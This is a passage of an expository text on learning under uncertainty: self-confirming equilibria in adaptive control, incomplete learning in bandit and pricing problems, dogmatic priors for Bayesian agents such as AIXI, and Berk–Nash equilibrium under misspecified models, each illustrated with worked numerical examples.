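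### Could the wrong model still give the right controller?

Polderman's *On the Necessity of Identifying the True Parameter in Adaptive LQ Control* (1986) shows that a learner in linear-quadratic control that converges to the wrong a and b almost never has the best gain for the true system, even though many different plants share that gain. An engineer may care only about the gain, but getting it right almost always requires the right a and b too.

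The report defines two sets of models. G contains the models that fit the data the true system produces under the model's own controller, and H contains the models whose optimal controller is also optimal for the true system. A learner can settle only on a model in G, and an engineer would like that model to be in H too. For the boiler, each set is a curve in the plane of possible (a, b). Both curves pass through the true plant's parameters, and Polderman asks where else they meet.

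Suppose a model is in both G and H. Because it is in G, the inequality above implies that its lowest cost is at least as high as the true system's. Because it is also in H, its controller is the true optimal controller, and the model and the true system behave identically under that controller. Swapping their roles in the same argument shows that the true system's lowest cost is at least as high as the model's, so the two costs are equal.

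The rest is algebra. With noise of variance 1, the optimal gain for the boiler satisfies

bPf = rk,

where P is the lowest achievable cost, f is the closed-loop factor and r is the price of control, so far equal to 1. If a model lies in both G and H, it shares P, f and k with the true plant. Only b is left, and the equation determines it. If the true plant is (1, 1), the equation reads b × 1.618 × 0.382 = 0.618, so b = 1. The line a = 0.382 + 0.618b then gives a = 1.

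With several state variables, a matrix A replaces a, and the same step works whenever A is invertible. Polderman calls this the generic case, since a randomly chosen matrix is almost always invertible. In continuous time, the result holds without this condition. The theorem applies only if the control has some effect, so it covers a heater with b = 0.01 but not one with b = 0.

Under the theorem, then, a learner that settles on the wrong parameters will normally have the wrong controller too, and will perform worse than it would with the right one. As Polderman makes explicit, the theorem does not show that a given estimation method will reach a wrong limit, or even that it will converge to G.

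### The exception of minimum-variance control

Now suppose there is no penalty on control, so that r = 0 and the only aim is to keep x small. Engineers call this *minimum-variance control*. The right side of bPf = rk is then zero, so f must be zero if the control has any effect. The best gain is k = a/b, and any model with the right ratio a/b gives this gain, whatever its value of b.

Polderman's monograph gives a noise-free example in which the plant's parameters are either (1, 1) or (2, 2) and the aim is to bring the output to zero. Both guesses lead to the same control, u = −x. The output goes to zero and stays there, so nobody finds out which guess was right. Polderman calls this a "conflux" of identification and control, as opposed to the conflict between them in the linear-quadratic problem.

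*Adaptive control with the stochastic approximation algorithm* (Becker, Kumar and Wei, 1985) proved that an adaptive controller can also settle on the wrong parameters when there is noise and the estimator is a simple recursive one. Unless a lower-order controller would also be optimal, the estimates converge to a random multiple of the true parameters. The multiplier differs from 1 with positive probability, and in some cases with probability one. The controller still computes the right control law, because the multiplier cancels.

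This partly explains the early optimism about self-tuning controllers. Theory from the 1970s on minimum-variance control showed that if the estimates converge, even to wrong values, the controller ends up minimising the variance of the output. That result depended on the choice of objective.

It also holds only while the objective stays the same. Suppose the true plant is (1, 1), the estimate is (2, 2), and the objective now penalises control as heavily as deviations. The optimal gain is 0.883 for the estimated plant but 0.618 for the true one, so using the estimate raises the loss from 1.62 to 1.80. This error is far milder than the one that destabilised the other plant. It also doesn't last, because the model predicts a closed-loop factor of 0.234 and the observed factor is 0.117.

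### Using the inequality to escape

If self-confirmed models can only be too pessimistic, an estimator can lean the other way. Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, built an adaptive controller on this idea whose performance equals what would be possible with a known model. Campi and Kumar extended the method to linear-quadratic control with infinitely many candidate systems. For the boiler, their estimator chooses the a and b that minimise

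Σ (x_s − ax_{s−1} − bu_{s−1})² + μ_t J(a, b),

where the sum runs over all steps s up to the present step t. The sum is the ordinary least-squares criterion. J(a, b) is the lowest cost achievable in the plant (a, b), so the extra term favours models that promise good performance. The controller then acts as if the chosen model were true, as before.

The weight μ_t has to grow without limit, but more slowly than log t. Kumar had shown that any one false model can gain only a finite advantage over the true model in the sum of squares, so a term that grows without limit will eventually outweigh that advantage if the false model predicts a higher cost than the true one. If the weight grew too fast, the learner might keep choosing models that predict very low costs but don't fit the data.

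With infinitely many candidates, the finite advantages no longer have a common upper limit, so the 1983 proof fails. Campi and Kumar instead compare each candidate with a hybrid model, which takes its values from least squares in the excited directions and from the true system in the unexcited ones. The hybrid converges to the true system, and least squares has only a bounded advantage over it.

They then prove two results about the estimates. First, in the limit, the chosen models never predict a cost higher than the true optimum. Second, they mispredict the closed-loop behaviour only rarely, at a number of steps that grows no faster than μ_t. The controller's actual cost is therefore nearly always close to the predicted cost, which is at most the true optimum. Since no controller can beat the optimum, the long-run average cost must equal it.

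This result concerns the limit, and the learner can take extremely long to drop a wrong candidate. Suppose the candidates are (1, 1) and (3.472, 5), and the second is true. Their lowest costs are 1.618 and 1.469, a difference of 0.149. If early noise has given (1, 1) an advantage of 1 in the sum of squares, the learner will drop it once 0.149μ_t exceeds 1, or μ_t exceeds 6.7. That takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ steps if μ_t is the square root of log t, but only two steps if μ_t is ten times as large. The theorem allows both choices. Campi and Kumar suspect that their bound on the growth of μ_t is too conservative.

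Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020) prove a finite-time guarantee for a reward-biased estimator. In finite Markov decision problems, a learner using it has *regret* of order log T, where regret is the total amount by which the learner falls short of the best policy over T steps. In their simulations, the estimator did better than two established exploration methods. Their proof sets the strength of the bias using the gap between the best policy and the second-best one, which a learner would rarely know.

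Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) later applied this idea to neural networks in *Optimistic World Models*. They point out that fitting a world model to data and then training a policy inside it is a form of certainty equivalence. They added a term to the training of DreamerV3, a well-known program that works this way, to nudge the model's imagined transitions towards higher rewards. On a benchmark of Atari games with limited experience, the average score rose from 97 to 153 percent of human performance. In longer runs, the modified program scored nearly twice as much as the original on *Private Eye*, a game with rare rewards, but no more than the original on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The optimality proofs do not extend to neural networks, so the evidence that the method helps there comes from these scores.

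### What it costs to find out

The more common remedy is to disturb the system on purpose. In a rough calculation, the controller adds random noise of variance s to its adjustments, which increases the loss by about s per step. After t steps the squared error in the gain is about 1/(ts). The loss from this error is proportional to its square, because the loss curve is flat at its lowest point. The sum s + 1/(ts) is smallest when s = 1/√t, which gives a loss of about 2/√t per step. Over T steps this adds up to a regret proportional to √T.

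If normal operation already provided all the relevant information, the controller would need no added noise. The squared error would fall as 1/t, and the regret would grow only as log T. Over a million steps, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, although the constant factors also matter.

In *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018), Shirani Faradonbeh, Tewari and Michailidis proved that certainty equivalence achieves regret of nearly √T if the controller randomises its estimates slightly. They also showed that some kinds of prior knowledge, such as knowing which entries of the system's matrices are zero, can reduce the regret to the order of log T. Simchowitz and Foster (2020) proved that, for a completely unknown linear system, no method can improve on √T regret in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

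Recent work asks when a controller can avoid this cost. Liu (2026), in *Controller Identifiability*, considers systems close to a known model, within a distance that shrinks as T grows. Some changes to the system are invisible under the known model's optimal controller. Liu's condition, controller identifiability, holds if none of the invisible changes would alter the optimal gain, at least to first order. If it holds, the best achievable worst-case regret is of order log T, and if it fails, of order √T. (There is also an easy case in which no change at all affects the gain to first order, and the regret stays bounded.)

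Liu proves that this condition, though it sounds much weaker, is equivalent to identifying the whole system when A is invertible and the objective penalizes every input. This is the local counterpart of Polderman's theorem, with the same exception for non-invertible matrices. In the boiler example, the condition fails when a and b are both unknown and a is not zero, so the controller has to give up some performance to explore.

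Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR*, study what changes when some inputs are free. Their controller starts with a gain known to keep the system stable and adds noise for a short time, of order log T, then uses plain certainty equivalence with no added noise. If controller identifiability holds, the controller's expected regret is at most of order (log T)². The condition holds for the boiler with free control, because every invisible change multiplies a and b by the same factor.

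The larger example is a cart that has to balance a pole. The controller sends commands to a motor, and two things about the motor's effect are uncertain: its overall strength, and how it divides between moving the cart and tilting the pole. The division is determined by the pole's length, which can be measured with a ruler. When the learner knew the division and had to estimate only the strength, its regret over 700,000 steps grew about as slowly as expected from the theorem, but it grew visibly faster when the learner had to estimate both.

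Free control is not enough by itself to guarantee regret below the order of √T. Vignola and colleagues construct a family of systems for which no method can guarantee this, whether control is free or not. The systems have one unknown number, θ, which measures how the input affects one of two state variables. When θ is zero, the best controller does nothing and so learns nothing about θ. When θ is slightly positive or slightly negative, the best controllers make small adjustments in opposite directions, too small to reveal the sign of θ. The constant in their lower bound on regret is tiny, and with free control the bound gives no information until about 44 million steps have passed. The bound establishes how fast regret grows in the long run but is of little use over shorter horizons.

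Adding noise can be a problem because a machine may have safety limits or weak motors, and several methods rely on exploration just to keep the system stable. In *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize*, Fisher and Annaswamy (2026) separate stabilizing the system from learning its parameters. Their controller first adapts until the system behaves stably, which requires neither exploration nor a gain that is known to work. Once the system is stable, the controller adds a sum of sine waves to the input to learn the parameters and improve performance.

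The method has a proven regret bound comparable to earlier ones. In simulations, its regret was similar to that of other methods when they had a stabilising gain and were free to explore, and much smaller when they lacked either. But the engineer has to know through which channels the unknown part of the dynamics acts and, in the common case where each input has its own unknown strength, the sign of each input's effect. A controller that starts from the estimate (1, 1) and is restricted to positive values of b would meet that requirement in the plant (3.472, 5). It would still need the sine waves to find out that the heater is five times as strong as its initial estimate.

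## Would a learner that values information find its mistake?

A certainty-equivalent learner never sacrifices immediate results to gain information, but its ordinary actions may still give it enough. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, simulated a simple case in which they usually do. The response to a control x is 2.5x plus noise with a standard deviation of 3. The learner knows that the average response is proportional to x, but not the factor, 2.5. Its first control is 1. After every response, it estimates the factor by least squares from all its data and sets the next control to the estimate minus 1. The learner could be a doctor adjusting the dose of a drug, where x is the difference from a standard dose with a known effect, and more responsive patients should get more.

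In about 20 percent of 2,000 simulated runs, the estimate settled at 1 instead of 2.5 within 10,000 periods. When Keskin and Zeevi extended the runs to 30,000 periods, the same 20 percent were still at 1.

When the learner's estimate is 1, it sets the control to 0, and the response is pure noise whatever the factor is. The learner's prediction is right, so its estimate doesn't change. Unlike the advertising firm, this learner knows one point on its line, because the response to a control of 0 averages zero. Any other constant control would therefore reveal the factor, but the learner can still get stuck at an estimate of 1.

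### How the information runs out

Let J be the sum of the squares of all controls so far. It measures how much information the learner has accumulated. The least-squares estimate can be written as

2.5 + M/J,

where M is the sum of each control times the noise in that period. If J grows without limit, M/J shrinks to zero and the estimate converges to 2.5. If J stays finite, the controls must shrink to zero, since their squares would otherwise add up to infinity, and a control of zero means an estimate of 1. So the estimate converges to the truth exactly when J grows without limit, and in all other cases it converges to 1.

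An estimate of 2.5 gives a control of 1.5, which adds 2.25 to J each period. An estimate of 1.01 gives a control of 0.01, which adds only 0.0001, so the learner would need 22,500 periods to add as much to J as it would in one period at 2.5. Keskin and Zeevi call this a vicious cycle. They prove that it traps the learner with positive probability for every true factor other than 1, and for any control rule that rises or falls steadily with the estimate. The learner finds the true factor with probability one if it knows from the start that the factor lies in a range that excludes 1.

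Lai and Robbins published the first counterexample of this kind in 1982, against a conjecture that Anderson and Taylor had supported with simulations in 1976. In the 1982 example, the controls move to the edge of the permitted range and stay there, so the limits on the range seemed to be the cause. The newer example has no limits on the control.

A changing world does not reliably correct the learner's mistake either. When Keskin and Zeevi let the factor rise and fall between 2.5 and 4.5, the estimate still settled at 1 in 20 percent of runs, and when the factor followed a random walk, it did so in about 45 percent. When the learner's control is close to zero, its data barely reflect changes in the factor. Change helped only when the factor moved steadily away from 1, in which case the estimate kept up with it in more than 96 percent of runs.

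Forgetting old data can also help. If the last 100 controls were all about 0.01, an estimate from those 100 periods alone would typically be wrong by about 30, so the next control would be far from zero and very informative. Keskin and Zeevi prove that a learner can find the truth by suitably limiting its memory, without deliberate experiments. In this illustration, though, the learner escapes by using a control many times larger than any it would choose if it knew the factor, and a doctor would probably prefer a planned experiment.

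### When a test isn't worth its price

A learner can also plan its experiments. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each possibility, its *prior*, and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It chooses the policy with the highest expected total discounted payoff, so it counts the later benefits of anything it might learn from an action.

Suppose a known option pays 1 per period. An untried option pays 2 per period for ever with probability 0.3, and otherwise it pays 0. One trial shows which, and after a bad result the learner can go back. Let δ be the discount factor. Staying with the known option is worth 1/(1 − δ). Trying the other one is worth

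0.3 × 2/(1 − δ) + 0.7 × δ/(1 − δ),

because a failed trial costs one period's pay and the learner then returns to earning 1. Trying is better if 0.6 + 0.7δ > 1, that is, if δ is above 0.571. At δ = 0.5 the learner never tries. In three cases out of ten, it then earns half of what it could earn, for ever, and its decision was still the best one given what it knew.

A learner with a discount factor of 0.571 would be extremely impatient if a trial took a day, but when a trial takes ten years, discounting the future by 5.5 percent a year is enough to rule the trial out.

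*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) brought this problem into economics and gave incomplete learning its name. A seller who chooses between prices without knowing how well the product sells at each price is like a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". Rothschild showed that even a seller who plans optimally is not certain to find the best price eventually.

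The result holds for patient planners too, because trials are usually noisy. Suppose the good version of the untried option instead yields 4 in half of all periods and 0 in the other half, which still averages 2. A single zero is now only weak evidence against it. With δ = 0.9, the optimal planner tries the option and gives up after two zeros. A good option starts with two zeros a quarter of the time. With δ = 0.99, the planner waits for five zeros, which reduces the risk of abandoning a good option to about 3 percent.

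More patience reduces this further but never to zero. Francetich and Kreps (2023) write in *Choosing a Good Toolkit II* that it is well known that, with independent options and any discounting, the learner has a positive probability of optimally settling for a worse option. *Bandit problems with infinitely many arms* (2012) reports a related result by Banks and Sundaram that whenever an optimal strategy selects an option, it has a positive probability of selecting that option forever.

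Like the robot's, these learners' lasting errors tend to be underestimates. Psychologists and economists call this bias the *hot stove effect*. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that the bias persists even if the learner keeps sampling the options it dislikes, only less often, because it then collects less data to correct underestimates than overestimates.

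### A price that reveals nothing

In Rothschild's problem, options are separate and a test has a fixed minimum cost. A store that can change its price by a cent can test much more cheaply, at least per customer. McLennan showed in 1984 that an optimal planner can get stuck even when such small price changes are possible. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) explains and generalises his example.

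Each customer sees a price and either buys one unit or leaves. The chance of a sale falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the store knows that one of two lines is true. The numbers here are invented. Both lines give a 50 percent chance at $5. The chance falls by 12 percentage points per extra dollar along the steep line and by 8 along the flat line. The best price is $4.58 if the steep line is true and $5.63 if the flat one is.

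A store that gives each line a probability of one half, and thinks only about the next customer, charges $5. At that price both lines predict the same sales, so the store's belief never changes.

Suppose the store starts by giving the steep line a probability of 0.75. It charges $4.77 and revises this probability a little after each customer. If the probability drifts towards one half, the price approaches $5 and the revisions shrink, so the probability never falls below one half. It eventually settles at either one half or 1. Under Bayes' rule, the expected value of a future belief equals the present belief, so the two outcomes are equally likely according to the store's initial belief. The store always gets stuck at one half if the flat line is true, and a third of the time if the steep line is true.

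McLennan proved that this can still happen when the store gives some weight to the future. But a sufficiently patient store would run a proper test. At $4, the probability of a sale is 62 percent under one line and 58 percent under the other, so about 600 customers are enough to tell the lines apart fairly reliably. The test costs about 10 cents per customer, or $60 in total. Knowing the right line is worth 2.6 cents per customer on average, so the store recovers the $60 after about 2,300 more customers.

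A smaller price change would not make the test cheaper. At $4.90, the test would cost a tenth of a cent per customer but require some 60,000 customers. The best policy for a very patient store therefore jumps from one side of $5 to the other and avoids the prices in between.

With more than two candidate lines, the belief can sometimes get past the trap, but Loertscher and McLennan show that the trap can also attract it. The revisions shrink as the belief gets closer to the trap and grow as it moves away. For example, if the distance halves and then grows by half, it ends at three quarters of what it was. They construct such traps for any finite number of candidates, if the discount factor is small enough. They also explain that such an uninformative action is to be expected when a trial has only two possible outcomes, such as sale or no sale, and is otherwise a coincidence.

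*Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters* (Easley and Kiefer, 1988) covers a much wider class of problems. Under general conditions an optimal planner's beliefs converge, but the best policy leads them to the truth only in some cases.

### Doubt and false belief

The store that gets stuck gives each line a probability of one half, so it knows that it is uncertain and can calculate what learning the correct line would be worth. The robot in case (a), by contrast, is mistaken and sees no value in checking its estimate. Both are in self-confirming equilibria, since a belief may cover several possibilities if they all predict the same data under the learner's current policy.

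The difference matters to anyone who wants to correct the learner. In the first example, with δ = 0.5, staying is worth 2 and trying is worth 1.9, so a one-off bonus of slightly more than 0.1 would get the learner to try the other option. A learner that is certain the option yields nothing would need a bonus of 1. An engineer can also see the first learner's doubt in its probabilities and order a test, but would find no sign in the second learner's probabilities that a test would be useful.

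Bayesian updating offers some protection against false certainty. If the prior gives the truth a positive probability, that probability almost surely never shrinks to zero, whatever the learner does. But the prior may have made it tiny to begin with. In the first example, testing the untried option is worthwhile when the probability p that it is good is above (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). At δ = 0.99 that threshold is about 1 percent, so even this patient learner will never test an option that it thinks has a 1 in 200 chance of being good.

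### The dogmatic prior

One possible solution is a sufficiently open-minded prior. In 2000, Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that no computer can run. Its prior is about as open-minded as a prior can be, giving positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected discounted reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that researchers conjectured AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment.

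Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how to construct, for almost any policy, a prior of this kind that locks the agent into that policy. In their setup, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of its future rewards.

1. Choose any computable policy π, however bad, and a small number ε. Let ξ be an ordinary prior over all computable environments, treated as a single environment.
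2. Define another environment, ν, that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. At the first departure from π, the reward drops to 0 and stays there for ever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
3. Combine the two, with a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. Every computable environment still has a positive weight.
4. While the agent follows π, both parts give the same probability to everything it observes. Bayes' rule therefore never changes their ratio, and the probability of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε).
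5. If the agent departs from π, it expects at most ε/(1 + ε), because it gets nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ. If it expects more than ε from π, it follows π.

With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that any departure from the policy π leads to hell, and it will keep to π as long as it expects an average reward above 0.01. If its task is to predict a sequence of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right, the agent still follows π. It earns a third of the possible reward, while random guessing would earn half. Its forecast of its own reward still converges to the correct value.

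Patience doesn't help this agent, because it expects never to recover if it deviates from the policy. If a failed trial in the earlier example left the learner with 0 forever, trying would be worth 0.6 per period, compared with 1 for not trying, at any discount factor. Foresight is even a disadvantage in the prediction task. Leike and Hutter note that an agent that cares only about the next bit does learn to predict the sequence. When it expects the policy's next guess to be wrong, it loses nothing by guessing differently.

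The construction does not depend on AIXI's enormous set of candidates. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to environment classes that do not contain the mixture itself, and Leike and Hutter point out that Bayesian learners in general are vulnerable if their designers can weight the candidates however they like. An important exception is a class of environments where every mistake can be undone. The learner then has no hell to fear, and a Bayesian planner whose horizon keeps growing eventually acts optimally.

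Leike and Hutter designed this prior to cause trouble, and they call it unnatural themselves. The theorem shows that a bad prior exists, but not that a sensible designer would pick one by accident. Still, it is hard to say formally what makes a prior natural. AIXI's prior usually favours environments with short programs, so it depends on the programming language. One could require that the chosen language and a standard one be easy to translate into each other, but this may not exclude the dogmatic language. For ε = 0.01, running the standard language's programs on the dogmatic one takes only 7 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the policy is simple, as "do nothing" is. The requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

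In pure prediction, the choice of language adds at most a fixed number of errors, and the data eventually outweigh it. But an agent that acts may never collect the data that would outweigh its prior.

### Agents that explore anyway

The usual response is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. The goal is *asymptotic optimality*, which means the gap between the agent's expected future reward and the best achievable expected future reward shrinks to zero, whichever candidate environment is the true one.

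*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves this, on average over the agent's possible histories, for Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the first example, it draws "the untried option is good" with probability 0.3 each time, so it soon tries the option, however impatient it is. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01, each draw has about a 1 percent chance of leaving out the invented hell, so the agent will eventually depart from π and discover that nothing terrible happens. The proof requires the true environment to be among the candidates.

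An agent that uses posterior sampling can give up far too much reward to learn. Suppose one option yields 0.99, and one of 100 others yields 1 while the rest yield nothing. The agent tries about 50 of the others before it finds the best one, and then needs roughly 5,000 periods to make up the loss at 0.01 per period. An impatient Bayesian planner would choose the 0.99 option and never try the others.

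Posterior sampling doesn't always produce a correct model either. It tries only actions that are optimal under some candidate model, so its predictions about other actions can stay wrong. For a robot like the one in case (c), which needs its estimate of the bridge's strength only when the road closes, one of those predictions may be the one that matters. BayesExp, an agent that Lattimore designed in 2013, has phases in which it explores purely to gain information, and it does learn to predict what would happen under other policies. But to do so, it has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

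*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes Inq, a more selective explorer that is more likely to make an expedition the more it expects to learn from it. If Inq's planning horizon is bounded, its shortfall shrinks to zero with probability one in every computable environment, which is a stronger guarantee than posterior sampling offers.

None of these guarantees gives an agent a reason to avoid traps. As Leike and colleagues point out, once an agent is in a trap it can't escape, all its actions are equally bad, so each counts as optimal. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that, unless near-perfect rewards are guaranteed forever, an agent with Inq's kind of guarantee eventually makes every conceivable event, including its own destruction, either happen or become impossible to bring about.

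## What if none of the models under consideration is true?

The guarantee for posterior sampling holds only if the true environment is among the candidates. In practice, every candidate usually leaves something out, which makes the set *misspecified*. A model from such a set can still match everything its user observes, as an example from monetary policy shows.

### A government that ignores expectations

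In 1999 the economist Thomas Sargent analysed a government that believes in a fixed trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In the true economy of this example, inflation lowers unemployment only when it takes people by surprise:

U = u − b(i − e) + noise.

Here U is unemployment, i is inflation and e is the inflation that the public expected. The number u is *natural unemployment*, the average level when people forecast inflation correctly, and b is the effect of one point of surprise inflation. The government sets a target x, and actual inflation misses it by a small random amount. The government's model leaves out e:

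U = c − ki + noise.

It estimates c and k from past data and tries to minimize U² + i². Three steps lead to the rest point.

1. Under the model, the best target minimises (c − kx)² + x², which gives x = kc/(1 + k²).
2. The public knows the target and expects it, so e = x. The true equation becomes U = (u + bx) − bi + noise. As long as the target stays the same, this is a straight line in i, and the government's model fits it exactly with k = b and c = u + bx.
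3. Putting these values into the first step gives x(1 + b²) = b(u + bx), and so x = bu.

With b = 1 and u = 5, inflation settles at 5 and the fitted model is U = 10 − i. The model correctly predicts unemployment of 5 at that inflation rate, but it wrongly predicts that zero inflation would raise unemployment to 10. Unemployment would actually stay at 5 once people expected zero inflation. Ignoring noise, the government's loss is 50. Zero inflation would reduce it to 25, but the model predicts that the loss would rise to 100.

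A government that started at zero inflation would learn from small surprises that k = 1 and c = 5, so it would raise its target to 2.5. People would come to expect 2.5, the fitted c would rise to 7.5, and the next target would be 3.75. Each round halves the remaining distance to 5.

The omitted cause is only part of the problem. Esponda and Pouzo (2016) show in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* that the government would end up with the same policy even if it knew that only surprises matter. When people already expect inflation of 5, an informed government that takes their expectation as given also finds 5 the best choice. To do better, it would have to commit to zero inflation in advance and be believed. A government using the false model can't see the value of such a promise, because the model predicts that low inflation always means high unemployment.

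### Escapes from the rest point

A government that weighs all its data equally settles at an inflation rate of 5. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, studied one that gives more weight to recent data, as a government might if it suspected the economy was changing. In their simulations, inflation stays near 5 for a while, drops quickly to about zero, and then creeps back up. They call the drops *escapes*.

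An escape begins when, for a while, chance shocks happen to raise unemployment when inflation overshoots its target and lower it when inflation undershoots. The trade-off then looks weaker than it is, so the government lowers its target. The public expects the lower inflation, so unemployment doesn't rise. This large fall in inflation without higher unemployment weakens the estimated trade-off further, and the government lowers its target again. QuantEcon's *Escaping Nash Inflation*, an online lecture in computational economics, computes the likely route for b = 1 and u = 5. The estimate of k falls from 1 to 0.02, and the target falls from 5 to 0.12.

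Once inflation is steady again, the only variation left in it comes from surprises. These affect unemployment, so the government gradually comes to believe again that k = 1, and inflation climbs back to 5.

When inflation is at its lowest during an escape, the government believes that inflation has almost no effect on unemployment. That is wrong about surprise inflation, but it leads to better policy than the belief that fits the data at the rest point. Cho and colleagues call the rest point an "experimentation trap" because the government could learn what a lasting change in inflation does only by varying inflation more than it wants to.

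Escapes depend on how the government learns. In earlier simulations by Sims and Chung, with a different learning rule, a government that escaped did so once and then kept inflation near zero. *Impacts of Priors on Convergence and Escapes from Nash Inflation* examines this discrepancy and shows that the government's initial beliefs affect how fast and in which direction it escapes. Escapes can also make things worse. In *Escapist Policy Rules* (Bullard and Cho, 2005), the economy sometimes leaves its self-confirming equilibrium for a long spell of very low inflation and interest rates, much like a liquidity trap. Escapes are rare in the theory, but QuantEcon's simulations produce them often at the weights they place on recent data.

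### The Lucas critique

In 1976 Robert Lucas objected to how economists used statistical models to advise governments. A relation estimated under one policy may change under another, because people respond to the new policy. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) interprets the mistake of assuming the relation will hold as a false belief about off-path behaviour.

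In one example, a peasant can eat some seed corn, which is worth 1, or plant it and harvest 4. A dictator taxes 1 unit of the harvest in peacetime and all 4 in wartime, and war comes half the time. Planting leaves the peasant with 1.5 units on average, so the peasant plants, and the dictator collects 2.5 on average. An econometrician studies the tax records, sees that low taxes bring in 1 and high taxes 4, and recommends high taxes all the time. The dictator agrees, the peasant eats the seed, and revenue falls to zero.

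Trying the policy exposes the error, as with the robot that overrated the bridge. Sargent's government instead underrates a good policy. Fudenberg and Levine argue that such errors can last longer and so may be worse.

Some variation in policy may not be enough to correct wrong models. In another example, an international agency decides whether two countries should grant monopolies to a foreign investor, who has two units to invest. Each unit creates a total benefit of 3 under a monopoly and 4 under competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies and get one unit each. In one period out of ten, one country refuses, and the investor puts both units into the other. The agency's data therefore contain many refusals, each followed by zero investment in the country that refused, but no joint refusals. If both countries refused together, the investor would still invest in both, and each would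 have a benefit of 4 instead of 3.

Fudenberg and Levine also simulated how each kind of error affects the discounted share of time that a learner spends on the right policy when it plans its experiments optimally. The status quo is worth 0. In the Lucas case, the learner expects a new policy to be worth +0.2 on average, but it is actually worth −0.2. In the self-confirming case, the learner expects −0.2 and the policy is worth +0.2. With a discount factor of 0.5, the learner spends 10 percent of its time on the right policy in the Lucas case and none in the self-confirming case. With a factor of 0.9, the shares are 39 percent and 51 percent. Patient learners can thus lose more from overrating a bad policy than from underrating a good one, because they try the bad policy for a long time before dropping it. But when the learner expects −0.5 from a policy worth +0.5, it never tries the policy,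 even with a factor of 0.9.

The evidence that real governments were stuck in this way is weak. Fudenberg and Levine report a 2006 argument by Sargent, Williams and Zha that a self-confirming equilibrium can't adequately explain why American inflation accelerated in the 1970s or fell so sharply in the 1980s. Sargent, Williams and Zha prefer the explanation that the government misunderstood the trade-off and gradually corrected its error as data accumulated.

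### The best fit among wrong models

The model used by Sargent's government can match the data exactly at a fixed policy, but in many cases no candidate model can. Esponda and Pouzo introduced *Berk–Nash equilibrium* to describe where learning can settle in such cases. The name combines Nash with Berk, a statistician who showed in 1966 where Bayesian beliefs end up when all the candidate models are false.

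Let P be the true behaviour of the world and Q_θ the candidate model with parameters θ. Let d_π(s, a) be the visitation distribution of policy π. The misfit of a candidate is

D(θ, π) = Σ d_π(s, a) × KL(s, a, θ),

where the sum runs over all state-action pairs. KL(s, a, θ) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log P(s′ | s, a) − log Q_θ(s′ | s, a) when the next state s′ comes from P. It measures how strongly a typical observation counts against the candidate compared with the truth. A policy π and a model θ form a Berk–Nash equilibrium if

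- π is optimal under Q_θ, and
- no other candidate has a smaller misfit D under π.

If several candidates tie for the smallest misfit, the learner's belief may be spread over them. Off-path pairs have a frequency of zero, so errors about them don't add to the misfit. If the smallest misfit is zero, the model is exactly right on-path and the equilibrium is self-confirming. If it is above zero, the model is wrong about things the learner regularly sees.

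The 2016 definition covers games whose rounds are independent. Esponda and Pouzo extended it to Markov decision processes, in which actions also influence the next state, and proved that an equilibrium exists when there are finitely many states and actions. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extended the proof to continuous quantities, which two of Esponda and Pouzo's three motivating examples require.

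The parcel robot illustrates the definition, with new numbers. The road always takes 10 minutes. The bridge takes 6, but a hold-up adds another 10. Hold-ups occur on 10 percent of crossings with a light parcel and 50 percent with a heavy one, so the average crossing takes 7 minutes with a light parcel and 11 with a heavy one. The best policy is to take light parcels over the bridge and heavy ones by road, for an average of 8.5 minutes. But every model the robot considers has the same hold-up rate q for all loads.

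Suppose the robot always takes the bridge. Half its parcels are heavy, so the best-fitting q is 30 percent. The model then predicts an average crossing of 9 minutes, which is faster than the road, so the robot keeps taking the bridge. This is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A q of 20 percent lowers the average log-likelihood by about 0.028 per crossing. After 250 crossings, the data typically favour 30 percent over 20 percent by more than 1,000 to 1.

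The model predicts the average of 9 minutes exactly but is wrong about both kinds of parcel. An engineer who sorted the log by load would soon notice the error. After 100 crossings, a model with the two true rates would typically have a likelihood about 26,000 times that of the 30 percent model. The robot doesn't notice because Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with each other and can't reject them all, so the robot can become certain of the best one even though it is wrong.

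The robot also has a self-confirming equilibrium, like case (a), in which it always takes the road and believes that q is above 40 percent. The log then contains no crossings for the engineer to sort. Occasional experiments would get the robot out of this equilibrium and onto the bridge, but they would not lead it to the best policy, because the same route is best for light and heavy parcels under each of its models.

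### A price that never settles

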